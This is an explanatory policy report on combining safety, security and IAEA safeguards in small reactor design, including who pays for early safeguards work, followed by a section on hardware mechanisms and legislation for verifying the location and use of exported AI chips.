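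Designers can resolve most of this by keeping safeguards instruments on their own network, with no link to the systems that run the reactor. They can also install a data diode, a device whose hardware lets data travel in only one direction. With a diode, however, the IAEA cannot use the same link to adjust an instrument or ask for a lost file, so the instruments must store their own data until an inspector visits.

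The content of the data can be sensitive too, since a live record of plutonium movements would be useful to a thief. Encrypting the data helps, and delaying its transmission can too. If the timeliness goal is one month, inspectors lose little by receiving the readings a day late.

### Why inspectors cannot take shared data on trust

A radiation monitor beside a fuel route can warn workers of a high dose, alert guards to an unexpected transfer and count items for inspectors. Sharing one monitor for all three purposes saves space and cabling. But safeguards have to work even if the State is the adversary and the operator is helping it, so inspectors cannot rely on a reading just because the operator's computer recorded it.

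Suppose an operator shares images of its spent fuel pool with the IAEA and wants to hide the removal of a fuel assembly on Tuesday night. Its staff could resend Monday night's images. Authentication is meant to expose this. The camera calculates a code, called a digital signature, from each image and a secret key stored inside it. Inspectors can use the signature to confirm that the image came from that camera and that nobody has altered it since. The signed data must include the time and a running number, because otherwise Monday's images would still pass the check.

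The sensor itself has to sign the data, because a signature added by the operator's server shows only what the server sent. Even a perfect signature cannot show what was in front of the lens, which might have been a photograph of a full pool. Inspectors therefore also seal the camera's housing, check its position and compare its record with that of another instrument. Rokkasho's shared systems originally had little such protection, and adding it later was expensive.

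In practice, safeguards and security can share only some equipment. According to the Regulators' Forum, the IAEA will not use surveillance systems designed for a plant's own security, and the two surveillance systems must not interfere with each other. Designers can still let them share lighting and cable routes. Sharing is more promising for radiation monitors and accounting instruments, if the IAEA can take its own signed copy of the signal before the signal reaches the operator's equipment.

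### Features that help more than one discipline

Passive cooling can delay the consequences of sabotage, but only if it survives the attack. Williams, Cipiti and colleagues note in *Lessons Learned from Exploring Safety, Security, and Safeguards Interfaces* that outside forces would struggle to reach a site within an hour, but that arriving within eight hours is much more realistic.

Williams and colleagues also explain that security analysts might fail to protect the cooling system if they take their list of targets from the safety analysis, because a passive system without moving parts may not appear there. The Regulators' Forum's first recommendation is therefore that developers must justify, in a security assessment, any claim that passive safety reduces security risks.

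Having few openings in the containment building makes a plant easier to guard and inspect, and leaves fewer places for radioactive material to leak. Making the whole plant compact has benefits too, but it may leave attackers fewer barriers to cross and give inspectors less room to work.

A vessel that can hold a melted core reduces the release of radioactive material in a severe accident. It also keeps the nuclear material in one known place, which makes it easier to account for afterwards.

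The clearest example of the three helping each other at a real facility is Onkalo, the Finnish repository. Lahti and Mustonen, who work for Posiva, report in *Implementation of Safety, Security and Safeguards in the Finnish Encapsulation plant* that the company documents every excavated space and monitors the site for seismic activity. These records help show that nobody has dug undeclared tunnels or damaged the rock around the waste, and Posiva also uses these techniques for safety and security. The three disciplines can share this monitoring easily because unexpected digging matters to all three.

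### The Regulators' Forum's recommendations

The Regulators' Forum's report contains 28 non-binding "common positions" agreed within its working group. The group recommended that developers include security and safeguards specialists in the design team and approach the IAEA early. It also recommended that operators check every proposed change for its effects on both safety and security before making it. The group thought regulators needed enough specialists in each field and ways for those specialists to share information, but did not think regulators had to change their separate assessment principles.

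It also recommends using safety calculations in security work. Safety analysts estimate how often an accident will start and how likely it is to damage the core. Nobody can reliably estimate how often terrorists will attack, so security analysts assume an attack happens and calculate only the chance that it causes damage. They can then use the results to rank the plant's weak points.

The report describes three methods for combining the disciplines. One, by DeMuth and Badwan, first merges the operator's material accounting with the IAEA's requirements. It then checks safety against security and safety against safeguards, and finally combines the results. If a safety feature would weaken the security design, the team changes the feature and checks again. The working group calls the three methods mainly conceptual and says they integrate the disciplines only partially.

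The recommendations are more useful for finding conflicts than for settling them, because they include no order of priority. *Proceedings of the Workshop on the Integration of Safety, Security, and Safeguards* (Miller, Matrachisia and colleagues, 2024) records that speakers at a US regulator's workshop in December 2023 discussed what to do when requirements conflict, but the key takeaways do not include a rule either. Rolls-Royce SMR normally puts safety first, which is one workable rule, but it does not help when security and safeguards conflict with each other.

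### Sandia's systems-theoretic method

Sandia National Laboratories has tried to make the search for conflicts more systematic. Its method starts from the idea in systems theory that some behaviour comes from the way parts interact, so that studying each part alone will miss it. Williams, Cipiti and Evans (2021), in *A Systems-Theoretic Framing for an Integrated Nuclear Energy Safety, Safeguards, and Security*, sort these interactions into four types:

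- an interdependency, where work in one discipline affects results in another
- a conflict, where the aims of two disciplines oppose each other
- a gap, where a risk falls outside every discipline's analysis
- a leverage point, where a measure taken for one discipline also helps another.

Designers should try to remove or reconcile conflicts and gaps between safety, security and safeguards, and take advantage of places where they help each other. They may want to separate systems that depend on each other, or keep the link if it is useful.

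*Security, Safety, and Safeguards (3S) Risk Analysis for Small Modular Reactors* (Williams, Cohn and Osborn, 2019) provides the most detailed case, a hypothetical small light water reactor. The study used three separate analyses as inputs. For safety, a computer model simulated four versions of a complete power failure at the reactor. For safeguards, another model estimated the chance that a State could divert material undetected from a site with one, two or ten reactors, with and without safeguards. For security, analysts compared three levels of protection against four hypothetical attacks.

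The team then compared the three analyses. The security analysts had counted any breach of the control room as a defeat for the guards. But in the safety model, working passive cooling kept the core covered for another 35 hours and prevented any release, even with all electrical power lost. So losing the control room might matter less than the security analysts had assumed, and losing the passive cooling system would matter more. The table shows the five interactions the team found.

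| Design choice | Safety | Security | Safeguards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Passive cooling | fewer accidents | new targets to protect | no effect listed |
| Redundant systems kept apart | one event is less likely to disable both | attackers must travel further | a complex layout makes it easier to steer inspectors past some areas |
| Strict access control | operators may be slower to respond to an accident | harder for outsiders and insiders | more assurance that nobody has entered a room improperly |
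| Fewer storage locations | no effect listed | each location is more attractive to thieves | fewer places from which to divert material |
| More frequent inspections | no effect listed | harder for an insider to act unnoticed | fewer opportunities for diversion |

The second row is the most instructive. Separating redundant systems is standard advice in both safety and security, so a specialist in each could agree on it without realising that it makes an inspector's work harder. The designer can keep the separation and give inspectors a clear route to every area. The last row also has a drawback. Williams and colleagues mention in a note that inspectors who visit more often learn more about the plant's security, so one of them could become a more dangerous insider.

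The team concluded that only the first interaction seriously challenged popular claims about small reactors, because protecting passive systems costs money that developers hope to save.

The method has had little validation. The team called its evaluation preliminary, and the results depend on assumptions about a hypothetical plant. The team could compare only some of those assumptions with data or expert opinion. The interactions are qualitative, with no estimate of how much each one changes the risk. Williams and colleagues say their later examples are not "comprehensive proof" either. A more convincing test would give the same design to three separate teams and one combined team, then compare the problems they found. Some of the interactions in the table look obvious, which is acknowledged in the 2019 paper, so the test would also need to show that the method finds more than an experienced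 engineer would.

### Whether to keep the disciplines apart

Safety, security and safeguards have different legal foundations and secrecy rules. Safety engineers publish what went wrong in accidents so that others can learn from it, but a security team that published the details of a breach might help the next attacker.

A better reason to keep the systems separate is that they guard against different adversaries. Inspectors check on the State and its operator, so they cannot hand that task to a joint team run by either. Combining systems can also create a single point of failure. The Regulators' Forum warns that a cyberattack on a plant's digital control systems could endanger safety, security and safeguards together. Three separate systems cost more, but an attacker would have to defeat each of them.

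Some experts also doubt that safeguards belong in the discussion. The IAEA's safety advisers left them out of their 2010 report because, at power plants, safeguards do not usually interact with safety as security does. In the IAEA's *A Systems View of Nuclear Security and Nuclear Safety* (2023), the same advisers and the agency's security advisers called for a common glossary, a common process for writing standards and a more integrated culture, but the report covers only safety and security.

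Supporters of integration can reply that safety, security and safeguards requirements already apply to the same building. Specialists have to agree on where each wall and door goes, and if they work separately, they just discover their disagreements later. They can make these decisions together while the IAEA keeps its own instruments and each regulator keeps its own authority. Secrecy is a manageable obstacle because analysts can, for example, use a generic description of attackers so that colleagues without security clearance can take part.

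This reply is convincing for a plant's layout but much less so for its monitoring systems, because shared data has to be trusted in a way that a shared wall does not.

### Belgium's legal duty

Belgian law requires operators of class I establishments, which include nuclear reactors, to apply their safety, security and safeguards obligations "in a coordinated, consistent, effective and efficient way", taking account of how they interact. *3S approach for advanced SMR designs in Belgium* (2024), a paper from the research centre SCK CEN, quotes the rule.

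The comparable US rule, which FindLaw reproduces, is narrower. It requires companies that run power reactors to assess possible adverse effects on safety and security before they change the plant or its security arrangements. It does not mention IAEA safeguards.

The Belgian duty is broader, but it falls on the operator, and a vendor may finish most of a design before there is an operator. SCK CEN is in a better position than most because it is planning a small lead-cooled demonstration reactor with several partners. If it also becomes the operator, it will be accountable for how well its own designers coordinated safety, security and safeguards.

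## Who pays for early design work, and why vendors and operators hold back

Belgium's rule binds the operator, but the designer makes most of the choices that determine how easily inspectors can work. Designers also have to pay for early safeguards work years before a plant opens, and most of the savings go to others.

Under a comprehensive safeguards agreement, the State and the IAEA normally each pay their own expenses. The agreement puts no obligation on designers or vendors, as Poirier, Whitlock and colleagues point out in *Supporting Nuclear Growth Through Safeguards by Design*.

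| Party | What early work costs it | What it may gain |
|---|---|---|
| Designer | engineers' time, specialist advice, possible delay | export sales, fewer late design changes |
| Operator | perhaps a higher purchase price | fewer retrofits, shorter inspections |
| State | staff time, research money | less work preparing for inspections |
| IAEA | staff time on plants that nobody may build | fewer inspector-days, better verification |

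According to Mayhew, the IAEA decided in the 1980s that unattended monitoring was worth installing where it would pay for itself within three years by reducing inspectors' time at the plant. A $600,000 system would have to save $200,000 a year. The IAEA could make this calculation because it would receive some of the savings. A designer benefits only if customers will pay more for a plant that is easier to inspect, or prefer it to a rival's.

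### The 0.1% estimate

In its 2014 guidance on reactors, the IAEA estimates that safeguards can cost as little as 0.1% of a nuclear power plant's capital cost if the project addresses them early. For a hypothetical $10 billion plant, that would be $10 million.

The IAEA doesn't give a source or calculation for this estimate, or say whether it covers only cable routes and camera mounts or also design work and instruments. The estimate is a best case rather than an average, since the IAEA's wording is "as little as".

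The guidance's baseline is a large light water reactor, which inspectors can cover with a modest number of cameras and seals. Rokkasho, a bulk-handling plant, needed far more equipment and an on-site laboratory, so the percentage for a power reactor can't be used to estimate the cost at a plant of that kind.

Microreactors have the opposite problem, because some safeguards costs do not shrink in proportion to the reactor. Suppose a $100 million microreactor needs $1 million of safeguards equipment and cabling, a tenth of what the $10 billion plant needs. That is 1% of its capital cost, ten times the IAEA's figure. The design cost per reactor depends on how many the company sells. If the design work costs $2 million, it adds $20,000 to the price of each reactor when the company sells 100, but $1 million when it sells two.

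The IAEA does not expect it to be worthwhile for designers to reanalyse diversion routes in reactors that inspectors already know well. Early work should therefore help most with unfamiliar designs, which often come from the companies with the least money.

### What retrofits have cost

Whether early work is a good investment also depends on the cost of leaving it until later. It pays for itself if:

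cost of early work < chance of needing a retrofit × cost of the retrofit

Spending $1 million to avoid a $10 million retrofit makes sense if the chance of needing the retrofit is above 10%. For a company that expects to build only in the United States, that chance is close to zero. If the operator would pay for the retrofit, the designer has little financial reason to prevent it, however likely it is.

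Few retrofit costs have been documented. Mayhew quotes former IAEA officials who recalled that installing unattended monitoring in existing plants was "costly, time consuming, had considerable impact on the operator", and made safeguards less effective because of the compromises involved. They gave no figures. The published accounts of the changes to Rokkasho's input tank and of Tokai's ten-year improvement plan also omit costs. The IAEA identifies power supplies and secure data connections as some of the most expensive things to add later, but doesn't say how much they cost. Its guidance includes a graph in which the cost of correcting a design rises by orders of magnitude as a project proceeds, but the IAEA labels the example hypothetical.

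The AP300 is a small pressurised water reactor designed by the American company Westinghouse and based on its larger AP1000. Westinghouse expects the AP300's compact buildings to make adding safeguards after the final design "a near-impossible task", according to *Reactor Designer Lessons learned on the Approach to Safeguards by Design* by Bredenkamp, Caretti and colleagues. This is an informed forecast about an unbuilt reactor, so it does not fill the gap in the cost records.

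A vendor's safeguards specialist therefore has little evidence to show a finance director. Retrofits are probably expensive, given how hard it is to run a cable through a finished containment wall, but that alone is a weak basis for a start-up to spend money on early design work.

### Designing without a specification

Whitlock and colleagues describe many reactor developers as small newcomers with a limited range of skills. Universities rarely teach safeguards to nuclear engineers. Companies design mainly around safety and cost, and tend to treat safeguards as a task for the end of construction, when staff prepare to account for nuclear material. Third Way, a Washington think tank, notes in *Preparing Advanced Nuclear for Global Deployment* that vendors planning to build in the United States put the NRC's standards first, a sensible priority for companies that cannot yet build anything.

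Large vendors can lack safeguards experience too. *Bridging the Gap* (2025) reports that Westinghouse did not have to provide for safeguards systems at any of the AP1000 reactors in operation, because all of them are in nuclear-weapon States. It also describes how the company now trains its engineers. Westinghouse is preparing to build AP1000s in Poland and Bulgaria, where the IAEA will apply safeguards in full.

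The AP300's designers complain that the IAEA's guidance is too general to use. They want to know how bright the lighting must be for the cameras, how much power the equipment needs, how long backup power must last, and how much space to leave for cabinets and maintenance. Without these figures, they rely on ordinary industrial codes for lighting and the width of exit routes, and those codes may not suit cameras or inspectors.

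The IAEA says in its guidance that nobody can choose exact camera positions until the layout is fixed. It refers designers to another IAEA document for the size and power needs of its equipment. That document helps with a single instrument, but designers still do not know how many a particular plant will need. The IAEA could give upper limits for each type of reactor, such as the most cabinets and the longest backup time it is likely to request. Designers could then reserve space before anyone knows where each camera will go.

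Whitlock and colleagues report that companies also hesitate to pay for design changes or new instruments before they have a customer. The companies fear that the IAEA's approach might change, and they point out that safeguards are legally the operator's responsibility. IAEA staff reassure them that the types of safeguards measures vary little between States and that a plant with lower inspection costs is a better product. These points are reasonable, but they don't guarantee that anyone will buy the reactor.

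Companies also worry about trade secrets. The IAEA has procedures for protecting their data, and the AP300 team suggests non-disclosure agreements so that designers can discuss drafts directly with the agency. Information now usually goes from the owner to the State and then to the IAEA, so the plant's designers may not take part in the discussion. The team thinks informal comments on drafts could reduce a wait of months or years to weeks.

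### Mayhew's circle

Mayhew describes a catch-22 in which the IAEA relies on governments and companies to put safeguards by design into practice, governments rely on companies, and companies look to the IAEA if they think about safeguards at all.

Besides worrying about favouritism, the IAEA lacks the staff and money to approach every designer. Governments that support its work also hesitate to contact individual companies. Mayhew thinks most developers either do not know about safeguards requirements or are not considering them, but cites no survey to support this.

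Some of the companies that do approach the IAEA want a "stamp of approval" to help sell their reactors. The IAEA does not approve designs, so these companies may get a list of extra work instead.

Several governments and designers have joined the IAEA's task on small reactors, so the parties are not completely deadlocked. Mayhew's account is more convincing as an explanation for slow progress than as proof of a deadlock. Buyers could also get vendors to act by asking for safeguards features, because vendors want their orders.

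### Westinghouse and the eVinci microreactor

The best-known attempt to weigh the commercial costs and benefits concerns Westinghouse's eVinci, a transportable microreactor of about 5 MWe that would run for eight years without refuelling. Wood, Bredenkamp and Grice presented the company's approach in 2023 in *Implementing Safeguards by Design for an Advanced Reactor*. According to Mayhew, the company identified four possible effects on its business:

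- higher capital and operating costs
- more design effort, and delays from additional requirements
- more uncertainty about the cost of the approved design and the time needed to bring it to market
- a larger market, because the company could sell to countries that require IAEA safeguards.

Westinghouse concluded that the overall effect was positive for eVinci. This conclusion depends heavily on exports, because three of the four effects are costs or risks. Mayhew reports the conclusion without figures. Wood and colleagues say the company still had to work out how to estimate the extra cost of building safeguards into the design. That cost is difficult to estimate because a cable duct or a wider corridor may serve several purposes at once.

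The company also has an interest in the answer, because it sells reactors, had already invested in the programme, and wanted governments and the IAEA to work with it. A year later, Bredenkamp, Ezelarab and Grice were more cautious in *Westinghouse Electric Company*. They expected safeguards to increase design costs and risk in the short term, but said that early reviews had found problems that would otherwise have required fundamental redesigns. This is the company's best evidence, but it is weaker because they didn't describe the problems.

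They also identified problems that spending on design may not solve. The whole plant has to fit into four transportable containers, which leaves little room for IAEA sensors. Few people will work on site, so the operator may struggle to find staff to accompany inspectors.

The export argument has since weakened. *Westinghouse AP300 The Winner Re-Enters the Race*, an article by the pro-nuclear advocacy group Generation Atomic that quotes the company, reports that Westinghouse moved eVinci from commercial customers to US space and defence markets in 2025. A Westinghouse announcement also gives defence and space as examples of eVinci's uses. But Power Magazine reports that the company is marketing a research-reactor version, so civilian sales remain possible.

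If most of the reactors go to the US government, Westinghouse may never recover the cost of the early work from sales to the larger market. The designers who spoke to the IAEA were worried about this risk. Westinghouse may still recover some of the cost through its other plants, because it intended the eVinci programme as a model for them.

### Why safety by design succeeded

The US Energy Department got its projects to consider safety earlier, under pressure from cost overruns and an independent safety board. *Safeguard By Design Lessons Learned from DOE Experience Integrating Safety into Design* (Hockert and Burbank, 2010) examined what advocates of safeguards by design could learn from that experience.

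In December 2005 the department's Deputy Secretary ordered staff to start changing the project rules the following month. They planned to issue a new standard in 2006 but did not finish until March 2008, partly because they had written it for designers and safety analysts, even though project managers control the order of the work and choose the team. The project managers' working group thought the standard was a design matter and took little interest. The final review then took nearly a year and changed the process substantially. The effort survived the delays because senior officials would not let it fail.

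Success here means that the department adopted the standard. Hockert and Burbank do not show that it reduced overruns. They also report that one of its main ideas, starting with very cautious safety assumptions and relaxing them later, had worked less well than intended.

Unlike the IAEA, the department also commissioned the plants, paid for them and approved the safety reports. Even so, its contractors have to follow a technical standard only if their contracts include the standard or a directive that invokes it, according to the standard's successor (DOE 2016). Nobody has a similar combination of powers over a private company designing a reactor for export, so a determined official in one government could achieve less there.

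Hockert and Burbank doubted that a process for IAEA safeguards alone would become established in the department, because the IAEA inspected so few of the department's sites. Contractors were much more interested in a process covering physical protection and their own material accounting. IAEA safeguards could be added to that process at little cost, though the designers would still need a separate list of the IAEA's requirements.

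### Licences, contracts, export rules and grants

Mayhew suggests making safeguards by design a legal condition of a reactor licence. Belgium's nuclear regulator, FANC (2022), warns that meeting the deadlines for submitting design information is not enough to ensure the best implementation of safeguards, so a useful condition would have to apply before those deadlines. Vendors object to the risk of delay. Westinghouse's principles for eVinci include avoiding substantial interference with the schedule or with safety-critical systems, and the AP300 team worries about rules that differ between countries. A company building only in a nuclear-weapon State could also object to paying for inspections that may never happen. Regulators could address much of these concerns by asking for a short safeguards assessment before licensing and requiring it in nuclear-weapon States only for designs offered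 abroad.

Buyers can act without a new law by putting safeguards into their specifications. This looks like the most promising of the four remedies, because the buyer will undergo the inspections and can make the supplier pay for late changes. But companies hope to make small reactors cheaper by selling the same design many times, which would be harder if each buyer set a different specification. The first buyer may also arrive after the main design choices have been made. Several prospective buyers could avoid both problems by agreeing on a common specification before they order. Countries new to nuclear power would probably need help to write one.

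Export conditions would apply to companies in nuclear-weapon States, where the domestic incentive is weakest. A vendor could reasonably object that it would lose orders to competitors from countries without such conditions. It could also complain that governments decide on export licences when the design is nearly finished. The conditions would be fairer if the main supplier countries adopted them together and announced them years in advance. Nuclear exporters already have a code, the Principles of Conduct, which supports providing for safeguards in new plants, but it is voluntary and does not oblige a reluctant company to act.

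Public funding is the most direct remedy for the start-ups' shortage of money. Participants in a workshop described in Third Way's *Redefining Nuclear Security in an Advanced Nuclear Age* supported funding for developers to work with security experts, and governments could also fund work with safeguards experts. Westinghouse has already received help from US national laboratories, including a three-day course at Los Alamos in 2022 and a review of the measures the IAEA might use at an eVinci site. Mayhew also wants governments to give the IAEA more money for design work.

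Companies might object that grants favour their rivals or require them to disclose confidential information. A government could offer every developer the same help and let them keep technical details private. In return, it could ask each developer to report what the safeguards work cost, how long it took and which design changes followed. A dozen of these reports would give vendors a better basis for a decision than the 0.1% estimate.

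## AI chips built to be verified

Designers of AI chips face some of the same choices as designers of reactors. An AI chip is a processor built for the calculations behind AI models, usually a graphics processing unit (GPU). Companies train the largest models on thousands of GPUs at once. Some researchers want governments to be able to check where these chips are and what their owners do with them. A hardware-enabled mechanism is a function built into the chip or its board to make such checks possible.

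The most immediate use is against smuggling. The United States restricts exports of advanced AI chips to China, but a Financial Times investigation cited in Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground* found that $1 billion worth of chips from NVIDIA, the leading American designer, had reached China in three months. Erich Grunewald, a researcher at the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, told Transformer that a shell company usually imports the chips legally into a third country, relabels them and ships them on. Some shipments contain 10,000 GPUs.

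An exporting government or the manufacturer would verify the chips, whereas the IAEA inspects a State under an agreement the State has signed. Chip buyers therefore have more reason to distrust inspection than States do.

### An identity the chip can prove

Inspectors can identify a fuel assembly by reading its number, but a number printed on a chip is not enough to identify it because a smuggler can print a false one. The manufacturer therefore stores a secret key in each chip and certifies the matching public key. Safeguards cameras sign their images with a similar secret key. To check a chip, the verifier sends it a random number to sign and checks the signature with the public key. The number is new each time so that the chip's old replies can't be reused.

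A correct reply proves that a device holding that key is running now, but not where the device is or who is using it. The verifier also needs a complete list of the chips the manufacturer has made, because it would never check a chip missing from the list.

Tamper-evident packaging protects the key and the circuits around it. Like an IAEA seal, it can show a mark if someone opens it, but an inspector has to visit to see the mark. If the packaging erased the key when opened, the chip could no longer reply correctly, and a remote verifier would notice the failure. However, a faulty chip might fail in the same way. Attackers who had physical possession of secure hardware have defeated its protections before, so a verification scheme should not rely on packaging alone.

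### What a reply time proves about location

A server at a known place, called a landmark, can send the random number and time the reply. Light covers about 300 km in a millisecond and no signal can travel faster, so the round trip limits how far away the chip can be:

maximum distance = 300 km per millisecond × round-trip time ÷ 2

Suppose a company has permission to use a chip in southern Malaysia, and the landmark is in Singapore. If the chip were instead on the Chinese island of Hainan, roughly 2,000 km from Singapore, its reply would take at least 13 milliseconds.

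| Fastest reply | Maximum distance from Singapore | Could the chip be in Hainan? |
|---|---|---|
| 4 milliseconds | 600 km | no |
| 10 milliseconds | 1,500 km | no |
| 20 milliseconds | 3,000 km | yes |

The 4-millisecond reply rules out China, but the chip could still be in Singapore, Kuala Lumpur or part of Sumatra. The check therefore cannot show that the chip is in the approved building. Landmarks in other places would narrow the area, because the chip must be within each landmark's maximum distance.

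The true distance is usually well below the calculated maximum because light travels through optical fibre at only about 200 km per millisecond, cables rarely run straight, and network equipment adds delay. The chip also needs time to sign, and if signing takes 5 milliseconds, the calculated maximum grows by 750 km.

A smuggler can delay a reply but cannot make it arrive sooner than light allows, so a fast reply is good evidence that the chip is near the landmark. A slow reply may only mean that the network is busy, so the verifier can repeat the test and use the fastest result. The landmark has to be reasonably close to the chip. From 1,500 km away, the round trip would take 15 milliseconds even over a straight fibre, and the verifier could conclude only that the chip is within 2,250 km, the limit set by the speed of light in a vacuum.

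The calculation also assumes that the landmark's reports have not been falsified and that nobody has copied the chip's key to a computer nearby. Chips that do not reply are a further problem. If 1% of a fleet of 100,000 chips were switched off or under repair on a given day, the verifier would have 1,000 absences to explain. The IAEA uses its significant quantity to help decide which losses matter most, but governments have not agreed on an equivalent for chips.

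According to Transformer, developers have demonstrated the method with NVIDIA's H100 chips. The Center for Cybersecurity Policy & Law, which opposes the US bill on chip tracking, calls location verification unreliable and ineffective at scale. The dispute is about landmarks, false alarms and keys, since the limit set by the speed of light is not in doubt. A demonstration does not show how many false alarms a large fleet of chips would produce.

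A chip's location also doesn't show who is using it. The Standard's *Nvidia faces new congressional push to curb China's access to AI chips* explains that some Chinese companies rent computing power from data centres abroad instead of buying the chips. A chip used this way would pass every location check. In November 2026, the US Commerce Department responded with rules on remote access. *Nvidia To Use Fleet Intelligence Tool To Combat GPU Smuggling* (Martin, 2026) reports that these rules require a licence to export advanced chips to Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia, Thailand or Brazil.

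### Attestation of software

Attestation is a signed statement from hardware about its identity and the software it is running. NVIDIA already offers a commercial version in Fleet Intelligence, its monitoring service for data centres. NVIDIA says a program on the host computer collects measurements of the GPU's firmware, the basic software that controls the chip. The GPU signs these measurements with its own key. A separate NVIDIA service then compares them with the expected values and returns a pass or fail. The check runs daily or on demand.

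Passing the check shows that the GPU is genuine and its firmware is unaltered. The owner could still be training any model on it, because the check does not cover the purpose of the computation. Approved firmware may also contain an undiscovered flaw.

Outsiders have to trust NVIDIA as well, because it issues the keys, supplies the expected values and gives the verdict. An international inspector would want to make the comparison independently. NVIDIA has published the source code of the program on the host computer, so customers can see what data it collects, but an inspector still would not control the check.

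### Logs of computation

Shavit (2023), in *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?*, proposed a way to verify what large groups of chips have been used to train. It has three steps:

- Firmware on each chip occasionally saves a snapshot of the model's weights, the numbers that training adjusts.
- The developer keeps enough information about each training run to prove how it produced those weights.
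- Governments monitor the chip supply chain so that nobody can assemble a large number of untracked chips.

Large training runs use many chips, which makes sampling effective. Suppose a company has 100,000 chips and uses 10,000 of them for a prohibited run, and each of those chips keeps a snapshot. An inspector who examines 29 chips at random has a 95% chance of including at least one from the run:

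1 − 0.9²⁹ ≈ 95%

If the run used only 1,000 chips, the inspector would need to examine about 300.

The second step is harder. To test the developer's account, an inspector could repeat part of the training and compare the results. Even if the developer is honest, the results can differ slightly, because chips may add numbers in a different order and round them differently. The inspector has to allow some difference, and a dishonest developer might hide a change within it. So although chips are countable items, checking their work can involve errors like those in a bulk facility's material balance. Shavit treated the proof of training as an unsolved technical problem.

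A chip could instead keep a simpler log. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (2025) gives workload size and operating hours as examples of what hardware might measure without revealing private data. Such a log would expose less of a company's work, but it would be weaker evidence of what the chip was used for. A thousand hours of operation could be spent training a model or answering customers' questions.

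### Limited links and expiring licences

Some proposed mechanisms would restrict what a chip can do as well as report on it. Two reports in January 2024 brought these ideas to a wider policy audience. *Secure, Governable Chips*, written by Aarne, Fist and Withers for the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), argued that many chips already had much of the necessary technology, though companies would have to make it more secure. *Hardware-Enabled Governance Mechanisms*, by Kulp, Gonzales and colleagues at RAND, examined two mechanisms in detail.

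The first, called a fixed set, limits the links between chips. Each chip can exchange data at full speed only with the chips on its approved list. The aim is to let a customer run a small group of chips but not join many groups into a large training cluster.

Suppose a training run needs 10²⁶ operations and each chip performs 10¹⁵ useful operations a second. A cluster of 10,000 chips would finish in about 116 days, while a set of 256 would take more than 12 years. If the next generation of chips were four times as fast, a set of the same size would need only about three years. A limit on the number of chips therefore has to change with each generation. The limit would also weaken if developers found ways to train models over slower links. Operators would need a secure way to replace a broken chip in the set.

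RAND's second mechanism is offline licensing. The manufacturer or a regulator issues a signed licence for a set amount of computing, and the chip counts down as it works. When the licence runs out, the chip stops or slows until it receives another. The owner can load the licence as a file, so the chip does not need a permanent internet connection. A smuggled chip might work at first, but its new owner would have to get the licence renewed.

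Expiring licences go further than any IAEA instrument and create new risks. Anyone who stole the key used to sign licences could renew smuggled chips, and a failure at the issuing office could stop legitimate data centres. In a country that fears the issuer might cut it off, an expiring licence is much harder to defend than a location check.

### A supervisor in a sealed enclosure

*Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (Petrie, Aarne and colleagues, 2025) proposes a more general system called flexHEG. The UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency commissioned the work. A secure enclosure would hold the AI chip and a small additional processor that monitors the chip's instructions and data. This processor could check that the chip follows agreed rules and prove compliance without disclosing the model. Governments could change the rules without redesigning the chip.

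*Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Petrie and Aarne, 2025) considers building the system into new chips, retrofitting hardware, or changing only firmware or software. One option is to adapt the network interface controller, which connects a computer to the network. The firmware option could reach chips sooner, but it cannot add a sealed enclosure.

*Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) describes flexHEGs as conceptual and recommends pursuing offline licensing and fixed sets in parallel. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) rates 20 mechanisms for monitoring, verification and enforcement on a four-point feasibility scale, and gives some more than one rating because their feasibility depends on the version. A government could have a simple usage counter much sooner than a supervisor that checks every rule, though both might count as "hardware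 verification".

### NVIDIA's Fleet Intelligence

NVIDIA first announced its monitoring software in December 2025 as an optional service that customers would install themselves. The software could read data from GPUs but not change how they worked. The company said its GPUs had no hardware tracking technology. According to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia tightens tracking of AI GPUs in Southeast Asia*, the software estimates where GPUs are by using network delays and data from the GPUs.

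On 30 November 2026 NVIDIA announced that it would require "neocloud" providers (companies that mainly rent out AI chips) outside the United States to use its Fleet Intelligence service. The service covered more than 100,000 data centre GPUs at the time. This is a modest share of the chips in use, since NVIDIA's own cloud service runs hundreds of thousands. NVIDIA said its staff would also continue to check chips at customers' sites.

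A smuggler has no reason to install optional software. But if NVIDIA requires buyers to enrol every chip, it has a reason to investigate any chip that stops reporting. This works only if NVIDIA follows up with its own customers, and according to Tom's Hardware, the company does not automatically receive location data from everyone who uses the software. Like a reactor vendor inspecting plants it has sold, NVIDIA would have some access to the facts but also a commercial interest in the result.

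NVIDIA has more influence over buyers than a reactor vendor's safeguards specialist has over a finance director. Few companies can supply comparable chips, so NVIDIA can make monitoring a condition of sale. An American reseller with customers in Malaysia told Martin that his company would adopt Fleet Intelligence if doing so helped those customers get approval for GPUs.

### The Chip Security Act

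The US Congress is considering a law that would require some form of verification for exported AI chips. The first version, the US Senate's *Chip Security Act* (2025), would have required location verification within 180 days of becoming law. By August 2025, a version in the US House of Representatives (2025) allowed a year for this. The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved a version in March 2026. The vote was 42 to 0, according to the bill's sponsor, Huizenga, in *UNANIMOUS*.

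Huizenga offered a more flexible text in June as an amendment to the annual defence bill. The US House of Representatives' *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33* (2026) would still give the Commerce Department a year to require a "chip security mechanism" on exported AI chips. But companies could comply without changing the hardware, because the mechanism could be a periodic inspection at the customer's site, a statement from a reliable company that controls the chips, or a location check using landmarks.

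The amendment states that it does not direct the department to require kill switches, geofencing (which disables a chip outside an approved area), or location checks that need physical changes to chips, though it does not impose a general ban on such features. It also drops the original bill's explicit instruction to study workload verification and ways to alter the functions of illicitly acquired chips. The amended bill is much closer to an inventory rule than to the research proposals for verifying AI training.

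The Senate's defence bill contained the Act in November, according to The Korea Times' *US lawmakers push for tougher China export controls in defense bill* (2026). In early December, congressional leaders agreed to include it in the final bill with minimal changes, according to Eastland's sources for *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales*. Congress had not yet released or passed that bill, so the June amendment is only a guide to what the law may require.

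### Kill switches and backdoors

NVIDIA's *No Backdoors. No Kill Switches. No Spyware* objects mainly to controls that could disable a GPU without its owner's consent. The company argues that a built-in control creates a single point of failure that hackers could exploit. Its example is the Clipper chip, an American encryption device introduced in 1993 that gave the government a way to read messages. Researchers found serious flaws in the chip, and it was never widely used.

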